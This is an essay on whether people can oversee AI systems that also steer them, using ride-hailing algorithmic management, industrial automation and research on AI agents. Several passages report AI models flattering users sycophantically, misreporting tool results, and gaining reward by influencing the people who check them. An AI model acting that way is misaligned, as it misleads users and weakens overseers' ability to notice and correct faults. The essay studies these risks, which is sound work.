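# Can humans oversee AI systems that are simultaneously steering their behaviour?

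## What it means to oversee a system that steers you

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers and companies rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Those who rely on oversight assume that the person checking a system judges it independently. Often the same system also steers that person, which means it changes what they do or believe through incentives, withheld information, game-like features or persuasion. Researchers disagree about whether people can still oversee a system that steers them.

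Ride-hailing is an everyday example. A driver for UberX, Uber's standard service, gets a trip request on her phone showing a fare, a pickup point and a destination, and has to accept or decline it. According to Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025), the fare depends on several factors, such as demand at the destination, and the company no longer posts the per-minute and per-mile rates that drivers could once use to calculate it. She does now see the fare and destination before accepting. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that most drivers previously learned both only after accepting, though they could estimate the pay themselves.

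Drivers may also earn a bonus for not refusing trips. Uber's *Introducing trips in a row* (2024) describes a bonus for drivers in select markets of 5% for each UberX trip they accepted in a row, up to 20%. Declining or cancelling a trip lowered the bonus by one level, for example from 20% to 15%. The fare shown on each offer includes the bonus. Lyft has a similar scheme, and its *Scheduled ride streaks* gives the example of a driver who earns $10 for three rides in a row.

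She can refuse the offer, but the company that made it also chose what she can see of it and penalises her for refusing. If a fault in the pricing software made her fare far too low, could she tell, and if so, what could she do about it?

### What an overseer needs

A careful definition of oversight came out of a week-long seminar in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, attended by specialists in AI, psychology, law and philosophy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight works to the extent that harms become rarer and less severe. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital uses a tool that flags bleeding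 in head scans. A radiologist can override the tool, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer checks whether the tool is getting worse over time. All three are overseers, who have to notice when a system goes wrong and can correct, refuse or stop it.

In the seminar report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The conditions come from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees effectively if and only if all four are present.

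Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would achieve. A physician who knows a disease well has better access than a novice because she will recognise when a machine's diagnosis is wrong. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A stop button on a factory robot provides it only if the button works.

Self-control means the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions tool, and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, may fully meet the other three conditions, which makes the oversight worse.

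On Sterz and colleagues' account, access, power and self-control also make a person morally responsible, so they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If steering takes away one of those three conditions, the overseer is not morally responsible for a failure they missed, even if catching it was their job. Gaube and colleagues warn about this arrangement, in which people are assigned responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and everyone else gets an illusion of human control.

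All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. None of them explicitly requires independence from the system. Sterz and colleagues list independent thinking among the circumstances that help, but they connect it only to epistemic access. Their example is a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then notices mainly the evidence that agrees with it. Steering can impair more than epistemic access.

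### Where steering does its damage

When a system is opaque, the person affected cannot find out how or why it decides, which weakens their epistemic access. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* reports that where fares vary with demand, workers know neither what the customer pays nor how much the company keeps. A driver offered $14 can still judge whether it is worth her time, but not whether the pricing software should have produced that figure, which an overseer would need to know.

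Penalties weaken causal power, though here the fit is looser. Susan, who drives for several platforms in Nairobi, told Human Rights Watch that her rating falls when she turns trips down, so she accepts requests in places where she feels unsafe. Her suspensions also made her afraid of losing her account for good. That fear is common among the 127 Texas platform workers whom Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) surveyed: 65 were fearful or very fearful of "deactivation", the loss of their account, and 40 had been through it. (The sample was not random, so the proportions don't carry over to other workers.)

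Sterz and colleagues would probably say that Susan still has the power to refuse, since they separate sham options from options that are real but unattractive. She can refuse, even though doing so has consequences for her. Gaube and colleagues give more weight to those consequences, counting the economic and reputational effects of an intervention among the things that determine whether it is feasible. On either view, permanent deactivation would take away her power to refuse, because a driver without an account has nothing left to refuse.

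Appointed overseers face milder versions of the same problem. Sterz and colleagues suspect that people who must file a report after every override will let some bad outputs stand if they doubt they could justify the override well. One remedy, listed among known interventions in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is to require a written reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing.

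Gamification covers the points, levels, streaks, badges and contests that management builds into work. Uber's top driver tier, for example, requires a customer rating above 4.9 out of 5 and a cancellation rate of at most 4%, maintained for three months. The worry is that gamification weakens self-control, because a streak gives the driver a reason to accept the next trip that is unrelated to the trip itself. But a driver who accepts because she has calculated that the bonus is worth it is still in control of herself. Gamification undermines self-control only when it keeps people working who would, on reflection, rather have stopped, and we can't infer how often that happens from the existence of a streak bonus. Designing for motivation may also help oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that making the overseer's work satisfying could bring their intentions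 closer to what the role needs.

Pay affects overseers' intentions more directly. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such a target may give an overseer a reason not to take a second look at an output, even when they know it deserves one and have the authority and concentration to give it.

Persuasion can weaken several conditions for oversight at once. It can change what the overseer believes is happening (access) and what they think is worth preventing (intentions). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sycophantic models validated users more often than human judges of the same situations did, and users trusted these models more than less flattering ones. A driver offered a bonus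 at least knows about the incentive, but an overseer whom a model has convinced that all is well has no such cue and doesn't want to press the stop button, even though it still works.

The conditions also depend on one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing a drone in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than participants who had one, though they may have known just as much. In California, Uber made access to information itself depend on drivers' earlier choices. Its *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) announced that only drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests could count on seeing the fare, destination and distance before deciding. Uber's reason was that pickup times had risen by 56%. A driver who refused too often could therefore no longer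 count on having the information she needed to judge which requests to refuse.

### Software that does a manager's work

Uber's app is an example of algorithmic management, in which software does a manager's work of assigning, pricing, monitoring, rating and disciplining. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2024) traces the term to a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft and sorts such systems by how much they leave to human managers. In a "conditional" system, managers step in when the software prompts them. A "high" system runs without needing them, and in a "full" system they cannot intervene.

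Ride-hailing is a rare example of the "high" kind. The software matches drivers with riders, prices the trip and tracks the result, and a driver may work for years without a human boss in any ordinary sense. *Rideshare Transparency* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) says this automated management lets the platforms operate at scale, and links its gamification, constant surveillance and opaque decisions to financial, emotional and physical harm.

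Warehouses mostly have the conditional kind. A tracking system counts the items each worker handles and compares the count with the rate, the number of items the company expects per hour. Human supervisors still encourage or discipline workers, but they do so when the software prompts them. Wood cites a study of Amazon whose researchers write that management "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics".

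### Models trained on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training the language models behind chatbots and AI agents, and it uses people's approval to help shape the model's behaviour. A model that has already learned to predict text writes two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that A wins about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the original model towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The scores reflect which answers raters prefer,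 so if raters reliably mistake a certain kind of wrong answer for a right one, the wrong answer scores just as well. A rating is one example of an approval signal, meaning any human response that a system treats as evidence that it did well. Clicks, acceptances and continued use can also be approval signals.

The difficulty grows when an answer is too long or too technical for the rater to judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. One method breaks the work into parts. For example, a person with no time to read a novel can check the summary of one chapter against that chapter, and then check whether a summary of the whole book follows from the chapter summaries. Another method has a second model point out flaws in the first model's answer to the person. In a third method, called debate, two models argue for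 opposite answers and the person picks a winner. These methods rest on the hope that checking a piece, a criticism or an argument is easier than judging the whole answer. They also give the overseer more AI output to rely on, which can mislead as well as inform.

### Four people who might be called overseers

An Uber driver can turn down a trip, contest a decision or leave, and so can a warehouse worker in principle. But Gaube and colleagues are explicit that oversight requires someone to give people the role, train them for it and place them in an organisation that supports it. Drivers and warehouse workers had none of this. Their experience is therefore evidence of how steering affects a person's ability to find out how a system works, refuse it and object to it, but not of how people perform when they are appointed as overseers. That ability has some value even without the appointment.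 At Dagstuhl, the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami spoke about "everyday oversight", in which ordinary users investigate and publicise algorithmic failures that formal audits miss.

The supervisor who acts on the system's reports comes closer to being its overseer. A warehouse supervisor has authority over workers, but may have none over the software that flags them, and may not know how it arrived at a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets a condition called "tracing", under which a system's behaviour should be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. A supervisor who is responsible but has neither that understanding nor that influence doesn't meet the condition.

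Paid raters judge AI outputs as their job, but they can't stop anything. Their judgments influence only the next version of the model, where they are mixed with those of many other raters. Gaube and colleagues treat retraining a system as a form of oversight, but developers decide on the retraining and raters supply data for it. Some raters may also be managed by an app, since Human Rights Watch lists data labelling among the kinds of work that companies now run through platforms. It interviewed taxi and delivery workers, however, so its interviews don't show how raters experience this.

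Some users approve the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks such as editing files or running commands. Whether they count as overseers depends on the setting. The AI Act does not require private users to oversee anything, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at the Dagstuhl seminar, but an employee who uses a system at work can be both user and overseer. Mitchell and colleagues find that in practice most of the burden of oversight falls on users anyway. Users have their own task to finish while they check the agent's, and after enough requests for permission they stop paying close attention, a pattern called "approval fatigue".

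Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to carry out individual actions, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the individual requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% alone can't distinguish careful users from inattentive ones. The 39% is better evidence that users are reading what they are shown, but a user can reject a plan because they wanted something else, without having noticed any danger.

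## Four answers to the question

Whether people can oversee a system that steers them depends on what the steering does to them. Researchers in sociology, engineering psychology, law and AI have given four different answers, mostly without responding to each other. Some were writing about factories or process plants long before there were AI agents to supervise, so turning their findings into arguments about oversight takes some reconstruction.

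### Steering defeats oversight

The sociologist Michael Burawoy spent ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory. Industrial sociologists had been asking since the 1930s why workers don't work harder. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1982, first published in 1979), Burawoy asked instead why they work as hard as they do. Fear of losing their jobs was only part of the reason, because wages depended less and less on individual effort. In the Social Science Space interview *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he said that where unions were strong, the issue was to organise workers' consent rather than coerce them. Consent here means willing effort towards management's aims.

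Burawoy found the source of that consent in a game. The factory paid operators by the piece, with a bonus for anything over 100% of the standard. Operators called reaching their target "making out". Some were satisfied with 125%, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140%, the ceiling everyone recognised (as quoted in Minotakis, 2026, *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*). Newcomers learned the game from the people around them, and foremen helped operators to make out. Workers sometimes competed for the easier machines, and they disciplined anyone who went over the ceiling. Making out was a work game, which workers create from their own work and in which they decide what counts as winning, whereas gamification comes from management.

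On Burawoy's account, the bonus mattered, but playing the game mattered more. Playing relieved boredom and gave operators a sense of achievement, and everyone who played had a stake in the game continuing. Conflict that might have arisen between workers and management arose among workers instead. Operators also had real choices about how to play, so they felt fairly independent of management while doing what it wanted.

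The argument, applied to oversight, starts from the premise that people who play a game take its rules as given and, if the game is good, want to keep playing. But an overseer has to ask whether the rules are right. A system that gets people to play well therefore stops them from overseeing it, even if it hides nothing and threatens no one. An operator trying to reach 140% might have the knowledge, power and self-control that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight, but lack their fourth condition, the intention.

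The premise that people playing a game take its rules as given looks too strong, even for the factory. When operators thought a rate was impossible, they held back output, and foremen went along with it. They were objecting to a rule while still playing the game. Burawoy could reply that they objected only to one rate, not to the piece-rate system, and he would probably be right. But the overseer of an AI system often only needs to notice a single problem of that kind.

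Minotakis raises a different problem. The factory told operators what the rates were, but delivery riders who try to "game the algorithm", by waiting near a popular restaurant or varying how many offers they decline, are guessing at rules that may change without warning. (Lindsey Cameron also found games in the work of ride-hailing drivers.) Minotakis concludes that consent is more precarious under an app, since a sudden change in pay can turn players into angry workers. This doesn't help oversight much, because the rider may be more suspicious than Burawoy's machinist but also knows less. Minotakis also suggests that smartwatches and social media have accustomed people to treating algorithms as experts, at work as well as on their sleep and diet. That would make steering easier, but he offers it as a direction for research, without measurements.

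Consent may explain why someone doesn't want to check a system, but even someone who wants to may be unable to. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

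Taking over requires skills that watching doesn't exercise. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching may have become inexperienced again by the time something unusual requires them to step in. They also lack a feel for the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

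Monitoring the computer is no easier, and Bainbridge calls the monitor's job "an impossible task". She says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear by what standard a human should judge the computer.

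The problems Bainbridge described do not involve steering. If anything, her operators wanted more control. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. The irony of automation is therefore an additional problem, and steering would act on a person who may already be bored and out of practice. As remedies, Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. She also thought that operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice.

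Mitchell and colleagues apply the irony to AI agents and make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes too many steps too quickly for its user to follow, so the user relies on shortcuts. Experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Chatbot users mistake fluent prose or citations for accuracy. The more people rely on these shortcuts, the less they practise weighing evidence and the worse they become at noticing when a shortcut has failed. Someone who learns a task with an agent may never acquire the skill.

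People may also like being steered. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found that users favourably rated exchanges that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

Their evidence is uneven. Some of it is developers describing how dull the work has become. They also cite brain recordings that show reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is a different task from supervising an agent. The studies of developers' shortcuts are more relevant, although a developer can save time with a shortcut without missing much.

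One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up, and that training models to reason better has also made them more prone to inventing tools or misreporting what a tool returned. The comparison with search engines does seem weak, but rapid change shows only that people have had little time to adapt, not that they are unable to.

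Another objection is that better explanations and logs will fix the problem. These would help, but reading an explanation takes the same attention that the user is running out of, and a wrong explanation can lead the user to trust the system more than they should. Better interfaces also can't cure the fatigue of a long session, which whoever organises the work has to manage.

The last objection is that well-aligned systems won't need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail them. Training on human preferences doesn't solve this, because tired people supply those preferences too. Their conclusion applies to agents as companies currently design and deploy them, and much of the paper proposes improvements. They allow that a differently designed agent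 might leave its overseer's abilities intact, so their position is weaker than the slogan.

### Steered people still see and push back

The sociology that produced Burawoy's pessimism also has a more hopeful side. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) borrows the economist Richard Edwards's idea that control at work is "contested terrain". Employers keep finding new ways to get more out of workers, who keep resisting to protect their autonomy, dignity and identity. Neither assembly lines nor written rules gave employers total control. When assembly lines set the pace, workers sabotaged machines, stole time, invented their own procedures and hid in bathrooms and corridors. When companies turned to written rules, workers made jokes, found workarounds or complied only as a formality.

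Kellogg and colleagues expect the same of algorithms, which employers use to restrict and recommend what workers do, record and rate how they do it, and replace or reward them. These systems take in more data than older methods of control, respond faster and are harder to understand. Workers resist them anyway, using tactics that Kellogg and colleagues call "algoactivism". Some workers act individually, for instance by refusing to follow recommendations. Others organise through platforms, argue publicly about whether the systems are fair, or take legal action.

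Workers have to learn something about the system to do any of this well. Jarrahi and Sutherland (2019) studied freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and called what the freelancers learned "algorithmic competencies". The freelancers made sense of the platform's automated features and used that knowledge to work with or around them.

These findings can support a fairly strong argument that such oversight is possible. A system can steer people only by affecting something they respond to, such as a bonus or a run of bad offers, so the steering can't be wholly invisible to them. Misreading the system costs them money, so they have a reason to study it closely. They can also compare notes with others in the same position. The company needs their cooperation, so it has to take some notice when they withhold it. On this view, a driver may judge the app better than an inspector who looks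 at it once a year.

The argument doesn't show that resisting a system amounts to overseeing it. A worker who hides in a corridor gets a rest, but the assembly line runs as before. If resistance is inevitable, as Kellogg and colleagues assume, examples of it don't show how much it achieves. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber, also disputes the assumption that algoactivism is equally open to everyone and follows directly from noticing a constraint. It finds that workers' tactics depend on their resources and on how they reflect on their situation. This seems right even for a simple tactic like declining trips to see what happens, which a driver who is behind on the rent probably can't afford to do.

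### Institutions can make up for fallible overseers

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't expect overseers to be reliable. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he argues that they fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Some defer to a machine when it is wrong (automation bias), and others ignore it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Democracies have long had to deal with officials who are fallible and sometimes corrupt. Instead of simply trusting them, democracies hold elections and keep courts independent, which gives citizens better grounds for trust. Laux proposes applying the same organised distrust to overseers of AI.

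He distinguishes two kinds of overseer. First-degree overseers, such as a doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis and then chooses the treatment, can affect a decision as it is made. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. Meta has both, with moderators who judge posts that software has flagged and an Oversight Board that hears appeals. In 2022 the board restored a post with a cartoon about the Colombian police, which Meta's partly automated system had removed.

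Laux sets out six principles for designing such arrangements:

1. Institutions should justify their form of oversight, preferably with experiments showing that the overseers do the job.
2. Auditors should rotate, so that they don't need to please a developer to get the next commission.
3. Groups should make decisions, because it is harder to corrupt twelve jurors than one.
4. Oversight bodies should have limited powers and check one another.
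5. People whom oversight has failed should be able to appeal or sue.
6. The public should know how the oversight works, including whether there is really a human involved.

Laux expects these principles to improve incentives, but is less sure about competence. Rotation may even reduce it, since auditors need time to acquire skill and experience. Groups can cancel out their members' errors or amplify them. The draft AI Act required two people to confirm certain decisions based on remote biometric identification. Laux notes that a group of two is almost always too small to improve judgement.

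Steering can also make a group of overseers less effective. Suppose each of three overseers misses a fault 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority misses it about 22% of the time (0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216). But if the system misleads all three in the same way, so that they always miss the fault together, the majority still misses it 30% of the time. Adding overseers helps only to the extent that the system doesn't mislead them all at once, which is a reason for some of them to get their information from sources other than the system.

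The four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues give the institutional view goals to work towards, because employers and designers can influence all of them. An employer can train an overseer and give them authority to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* links the conditions to job design: a chance to master the work supports epistemic access, while autonomy and a stimulating task support self-control.

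However, Sterz and colleagues suspect that self-control is often a precondition for the knowledge and the power, rather than the reverse. Someone who can't direct their own attention will get little out of a better dashboard or a stop button. An institution that responds to steering by giving the overseer more information may therefore be addressing the wrong condition.

Laux was thinking mainly of public institutions, and the bad incentives he discusses come from money, boredom, lack of time and dependence on the industry. He doesn't consider an AI system that itself influences its overseers. His approach extends fairly naturally to that case, since an auditor who reads the logs a month later isn't working for a streak bonus. But somebody has to pay the auditor and make the company hand over the logs.

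### Take away the reward for influencing people

The institutional view still depends on somebody resisting the system's influence. The remaining answer is that safety shouldn't depend on anyone resisting it, so developers should stop rewarding the system for influencing people.

When a system's reward depends on how people respond, it can get more reward by doing better work or by influencing people to respond more favourably. Influencing people is sometimes easier. More capable systems will find more ways to do it, and there is no reason to expect people's resistance to grow at the same rate. Oversight that relies on that resistance would then weaken as the need for it grew. Mitchell and colleagues give this worry some support, warning that a tired user's approvals can become training signals. Other researchers have tried to formally define incentives to influence people.

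People would still check a system built this way, so the proposal differs from the claim that alignment will make oversight obsolete. Its advocates want the system to gain nothing by swaying the people who check it. This is hard to specify exactly, because good explanations also change people's minds, and nobody wants to train a model not to give them. For a ride-hailing app, the obstacle is more commercial. The company offers a streak bonus because it wants drivers to accept more trips, and it would need a strong reason to drop the bonus.

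### Where the answers part

Five disagreements do most of the work, and each calls for different evidence.

1. Can people see the steering? Burawoy's operators knew their rates to the percentage point, and on his account they still didn't see what the game was doing for management. Evidence that drivers can predict a fare would therefore show only that they understand part of the system. We would also need to know whether they can tell how it is changing their own behaviour.

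2. Does pushing back correct the system? A driver who gets round a bad rule is better off, but the rule is still there for everyone else. The company may even learn from the workaround how to close it. For pushing back to count as correction, the fault has to be fixed for other people too, or at least reach someone who can fix it.

3. Does dependence silence those who see? Minotakis quotes Burawoy's later admission that he hadn't anticipated the political offensive against unions in the 1980s, and argues that coercion has since returned through the threat of unemployment. A worker who fears losing the job may notice a fault and say nothing. In that case a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a system works well.

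4. Do outside checks repair the damage? Laux's case depends on outsiders who are competent and don't answer to the company they inspect. Bainbridge's question about alarms applies to them as well, since someone has to notice when the check itself has stopped working. The most useful evidence would be cases in which an auditor, regulator or court found a fault that workers had missed, or got one fixed that workers had been complaining about for years.

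5. Do findings about work apply to persuasive AI? Machinists and drivers have an obvious conflict of interest with whoever sets their pay, which gives them a reason to be suspicious. Someone whom a chatbot has helped and flattered all afternoon may not feel any conflict, and a piece rate can't argue back when a worker objects to it. On the other hand, an employer can give an appointed overseer training, authority and a salary that doesn't depend on saying yes, so evidence from drivers could make the overseer's prospects look either better or worse than they are.

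## What drivers can see of the app that manages them

Ride-hailing drivers have no formal role in overseeing their apps, but they have every reason to study them, so if anyone can see the steering, they should be able to. A driver can see it in three senses. She may know that the app is steering her, for instance to keep her driving. She may know how it steers her, meaning which of her actions change which offers, and by how much. Or she may be able to prove it to someone who won't take her word for it. An overseer who knows only that a system steers people can be wary of it, but she needs some knowledge of how it works to recognise a fault, and usually needs proof to get someone else to fix it.

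### Before, during and after a trip

The app shows drivers different information depending on where and when they work. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 2014 a request came with the passenger's name, picture, rating and location, and the driver had about 15 seconds to accept it. The app didn't show the destination or the fare. It also zoomed in so far on the pickup point that a driver who didn't know the area couldn't tell whether she wanted to go there.

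Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe two systems in use in the United States by late 2023. In "rate card" regions, drivers saw a trip's time and distance and had to work out the pay in their heads, typically in under ten seconds, which one driver admitted he couldn't do. In "upfront" regions, the app calculated the pay for them. One driver said that those in lower loyalty tiers saw less about where a trip was going. In California, access to these details depends on a driver's recent acceptances, and Uber notifies drivers who are one request away from losing it.

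Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists more of the factors behind an upfront fare, including the length of the trip and how likely the driver is to get another trip quickly, but doesn't say how much each factor counts. For Romania, Uber adds that it will suggest slightly more on some short trips and slightly less on some long ones. A Romanian driver who gets a low offer for a long trip therefore can't tell whether it is one of these reductions or a mistake.

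An upfront fare is also only an estimate, and it can prove wrong during the trip. One driver interviewed by Nagaraj Rao and colleagues earned about $13 for a trip that kept her in traffic for an hour. New offers arrive while drivers are driving, and another interviewee got one on a bridge at about 60 miles an hour.

Between trips, drivers see a map of surge pricing, which temporarily raises fares where demand is high. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, point out that the surge rate depends on where the passenger is. A driver waiting in a zone marked at 3.5 times the normal fare could therefore get a request at 1.5 times. Drivers who tried to log off might see a message that demand was very high in their area. Uber often used the same language for predicted and measured demand, so drivers could easily mistake one for the other. When one driver complained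 that "the biggest night of the year" was dead, a support agent replied that predictions would never be completely accurate.

After a trip, it is hard for drivers to find out what the passenger paid. Human Rights Watch and Zhang (2024), the latter in *Demystifying Technology for Policymaking*, both write that drivers don't learn this. That can't be true everywhere, because *FairFare* (2025), which describes a tool for pooling drivers' records, reports an average customer charge of $24.71, against $13.60 in base pay, in data from 45 drivers. Drivers could also ask the passenger, but the subject rarely comes up. One driver quoted in *Beyond Riding* (2025) said that one or two passengers in a couple of thousand rides had asked how his pay compared with their price. One passenger's answer also wouldn't tell a driver much about the next trip, since Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same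 Ride* found that Uber and Lyft quote people very different prices for identical rides.

Drivers see their rating only as an average. In 2015 Uber averaged a driver's last 500 rated trips, so a single one-star rating in place of a five lowered the average by 0.008, too little to show reliably at two decimal places. Drivers needed about 4.6 to keep their accounts, though the threshold varied by city and some drivers got deactivation notices after low ratings on just their last 25 or 50 trips. So drivers knew roughly what put their accounts at risk, but not necessarily why a particular account had been deactivated. Zhang adds that how to appeal is unclear, and that workers can lose wages while a company investigates their case without their input.

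### What drivers work out together

Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 US cities, and 12 passengers. They also analysed 128 forum posts and comments and 132 of the companies' blog posts. All the drivers named online forums as a main source of knowledge, but the forums helped with some subjects much more than others.

They were good at helping each other with ratings. When a driver with a rating of 4.63 after 38 rides asked for advice, about 50 comments arrived within two hours. Drivers who asked such questions often reported back that the advice had worked. It may have worked less well than they thought, because an average over 38 rides fluctuates a lot, and a driver who asks for help when her rating is low will often see it rise whatever she does.

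The forums were much less useful for understanding how the app assigned trips. When one driver complained about a request from the other side of the city when other cars were closer to the passenger, colleagues sympathised, but nobody could explain it. Drivers also joked about surge zones that extended into a lake. It makes sense that the forums helped less here, since a driver can watch how a passenger reacts to a bottle of water but can't see the other drivers the software considered for a trip.

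Drivers can also agree on something that is wrong. Many thought passengers rated them as they would a restaurant or a film, where a perfect score is rare. Most of the 12 passengers asked said they were more lenient with drivers than with other things they rated. That is a small sample, and the passengers may have overstated their leniency, but the drivers had no way to check their own belief.

A few drivers knew more. One had learned that Lyft searched a wider area the longer a driver had been waiting, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Drivers who didn't know this blamed distant requests on a software error, or thought that higher-rated drivers were getting priority. Some drivers therefore saw a fault where, by another driver's account, the system was working as intended, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to oversee the app. An Uber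 or Lyft driver got a distant request while three other cars seemed to be waiting near the passenger. He assumed a GPS error and declined, and Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether he was right.

Rosenblat and Stark followed five Uber drivers' forums from December 2014 to September 2015, collected about 1,350 items and interviewed seven drivers. The forums' standard advice to newcomers was "Don't chase the surge", because the higher fares often vanished once enough drivers had arrived. Drivers can follow this useful advice without knowing how surge pricing works. Asking Uber didn't help much either. Its support staff, whom some drivers called "Uber's robots", often sent template replies. When drivers asked who received hourly pay guarantees, the staff said that Uber rotated the guarantees to be fair, but Uber didn't disclose the criteria.

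Rosenblat and Stark warn that drivers who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. Forum posters may also know more, in which case both studies make drivers look better informed than most are.

Nagaraj Rao and colleagues returned to the question with nine Uber and Lyft drivers in the north-eastern United States, who marked up screenshots of the app in late 2023. They also used a language model to sort about 1.4 million Reddit comments from 2019 to 2022 and found 31,340 complaints related to transparency, of which 23% were about how the companies calculated fares and 21% about bonus schemes. These figures are rough. In a test sample, human readers had identified only 55% of the concerns that the model extracted, although later steps were meant to filter out errors. The counts also leave out anything that drivers haven't noticed.

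The interviews show that even an advertised bonus can be confusing. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues describe Uber's "quests" as extra pay for completing a set number of trips, such as $25 for ten, as does Zhang. But one interviewee said that an offer of $200 for 40 rides paid nothing to a driver who had already earned $200 from those rides. She may have been describing a different promotion that guaranteed minimum earnings, or she may have misread the offer. Either way, she had trouble telling what Uber was promising her.

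### Why experience teaches so little

The drivers in Lee and colleagues' study were fairly new, with an average of 149 days on the job, and 19 of the 21 drove part-time. But veterans may not understand the app much better. One of the drivers interviewed in 2023, who had completed 23,000 Uber rides over seven years, said that the company was "supposed to take 10%" and took more than 30%. If he meant Uber's official commission, 10% was far too low, since Rosenblat and Stark put it at 20% to 30% for UberX in 2015. Other experienced drivers had mostly learned to ignore promotions and stick to predictable trips. That may protect their income, but a driver who ignores the surge map won't find out whether it is accurate.

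One problem is that a driver's earnings can vary too much for her to detect a small pay cut easily. Suppose that her hourly earnings have a standard deviation of 30% of their average, and the company cuts her pay by 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the cut with a standard statistical test at the 5% level, she would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/5)² ≈ 560 hours of driving before the cut and as many after it. The drivers in Lee and colleagues' study worked an average of 23.5 hours a week, or roughly 500 hours in total over 149 days. A driver working 40 hours a week would need 14 weeks on each side of the cut, with nothing else changing in the meantime. She would also have to keep careful records, which is hard to do while driving.

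Uber's system also changes while drivers are learning how it works. *FairFare* found no public timeline of when Uber changed its pricing in different regions. In the UK, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that pay and job allocation became less predictable after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Drivers who had spent years learning the old system could no longer rely on what they knew.

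Each driver also sees only her own offers. In the 2023 interviews, one driver described comparing two drivers' phones, which showed different pay for the same distance. Another had screenshots showing that Uber paid $1.23 a mile for pickups east of a New Jersey highway and $0.70 a mile for pickups west of it. He could document this because he worked in a rate card region, where Uber still displayed its rates. Drivers with upfront fares have no such rates to compare, and Uber's *More choice on trip requests* says they can't switch back.

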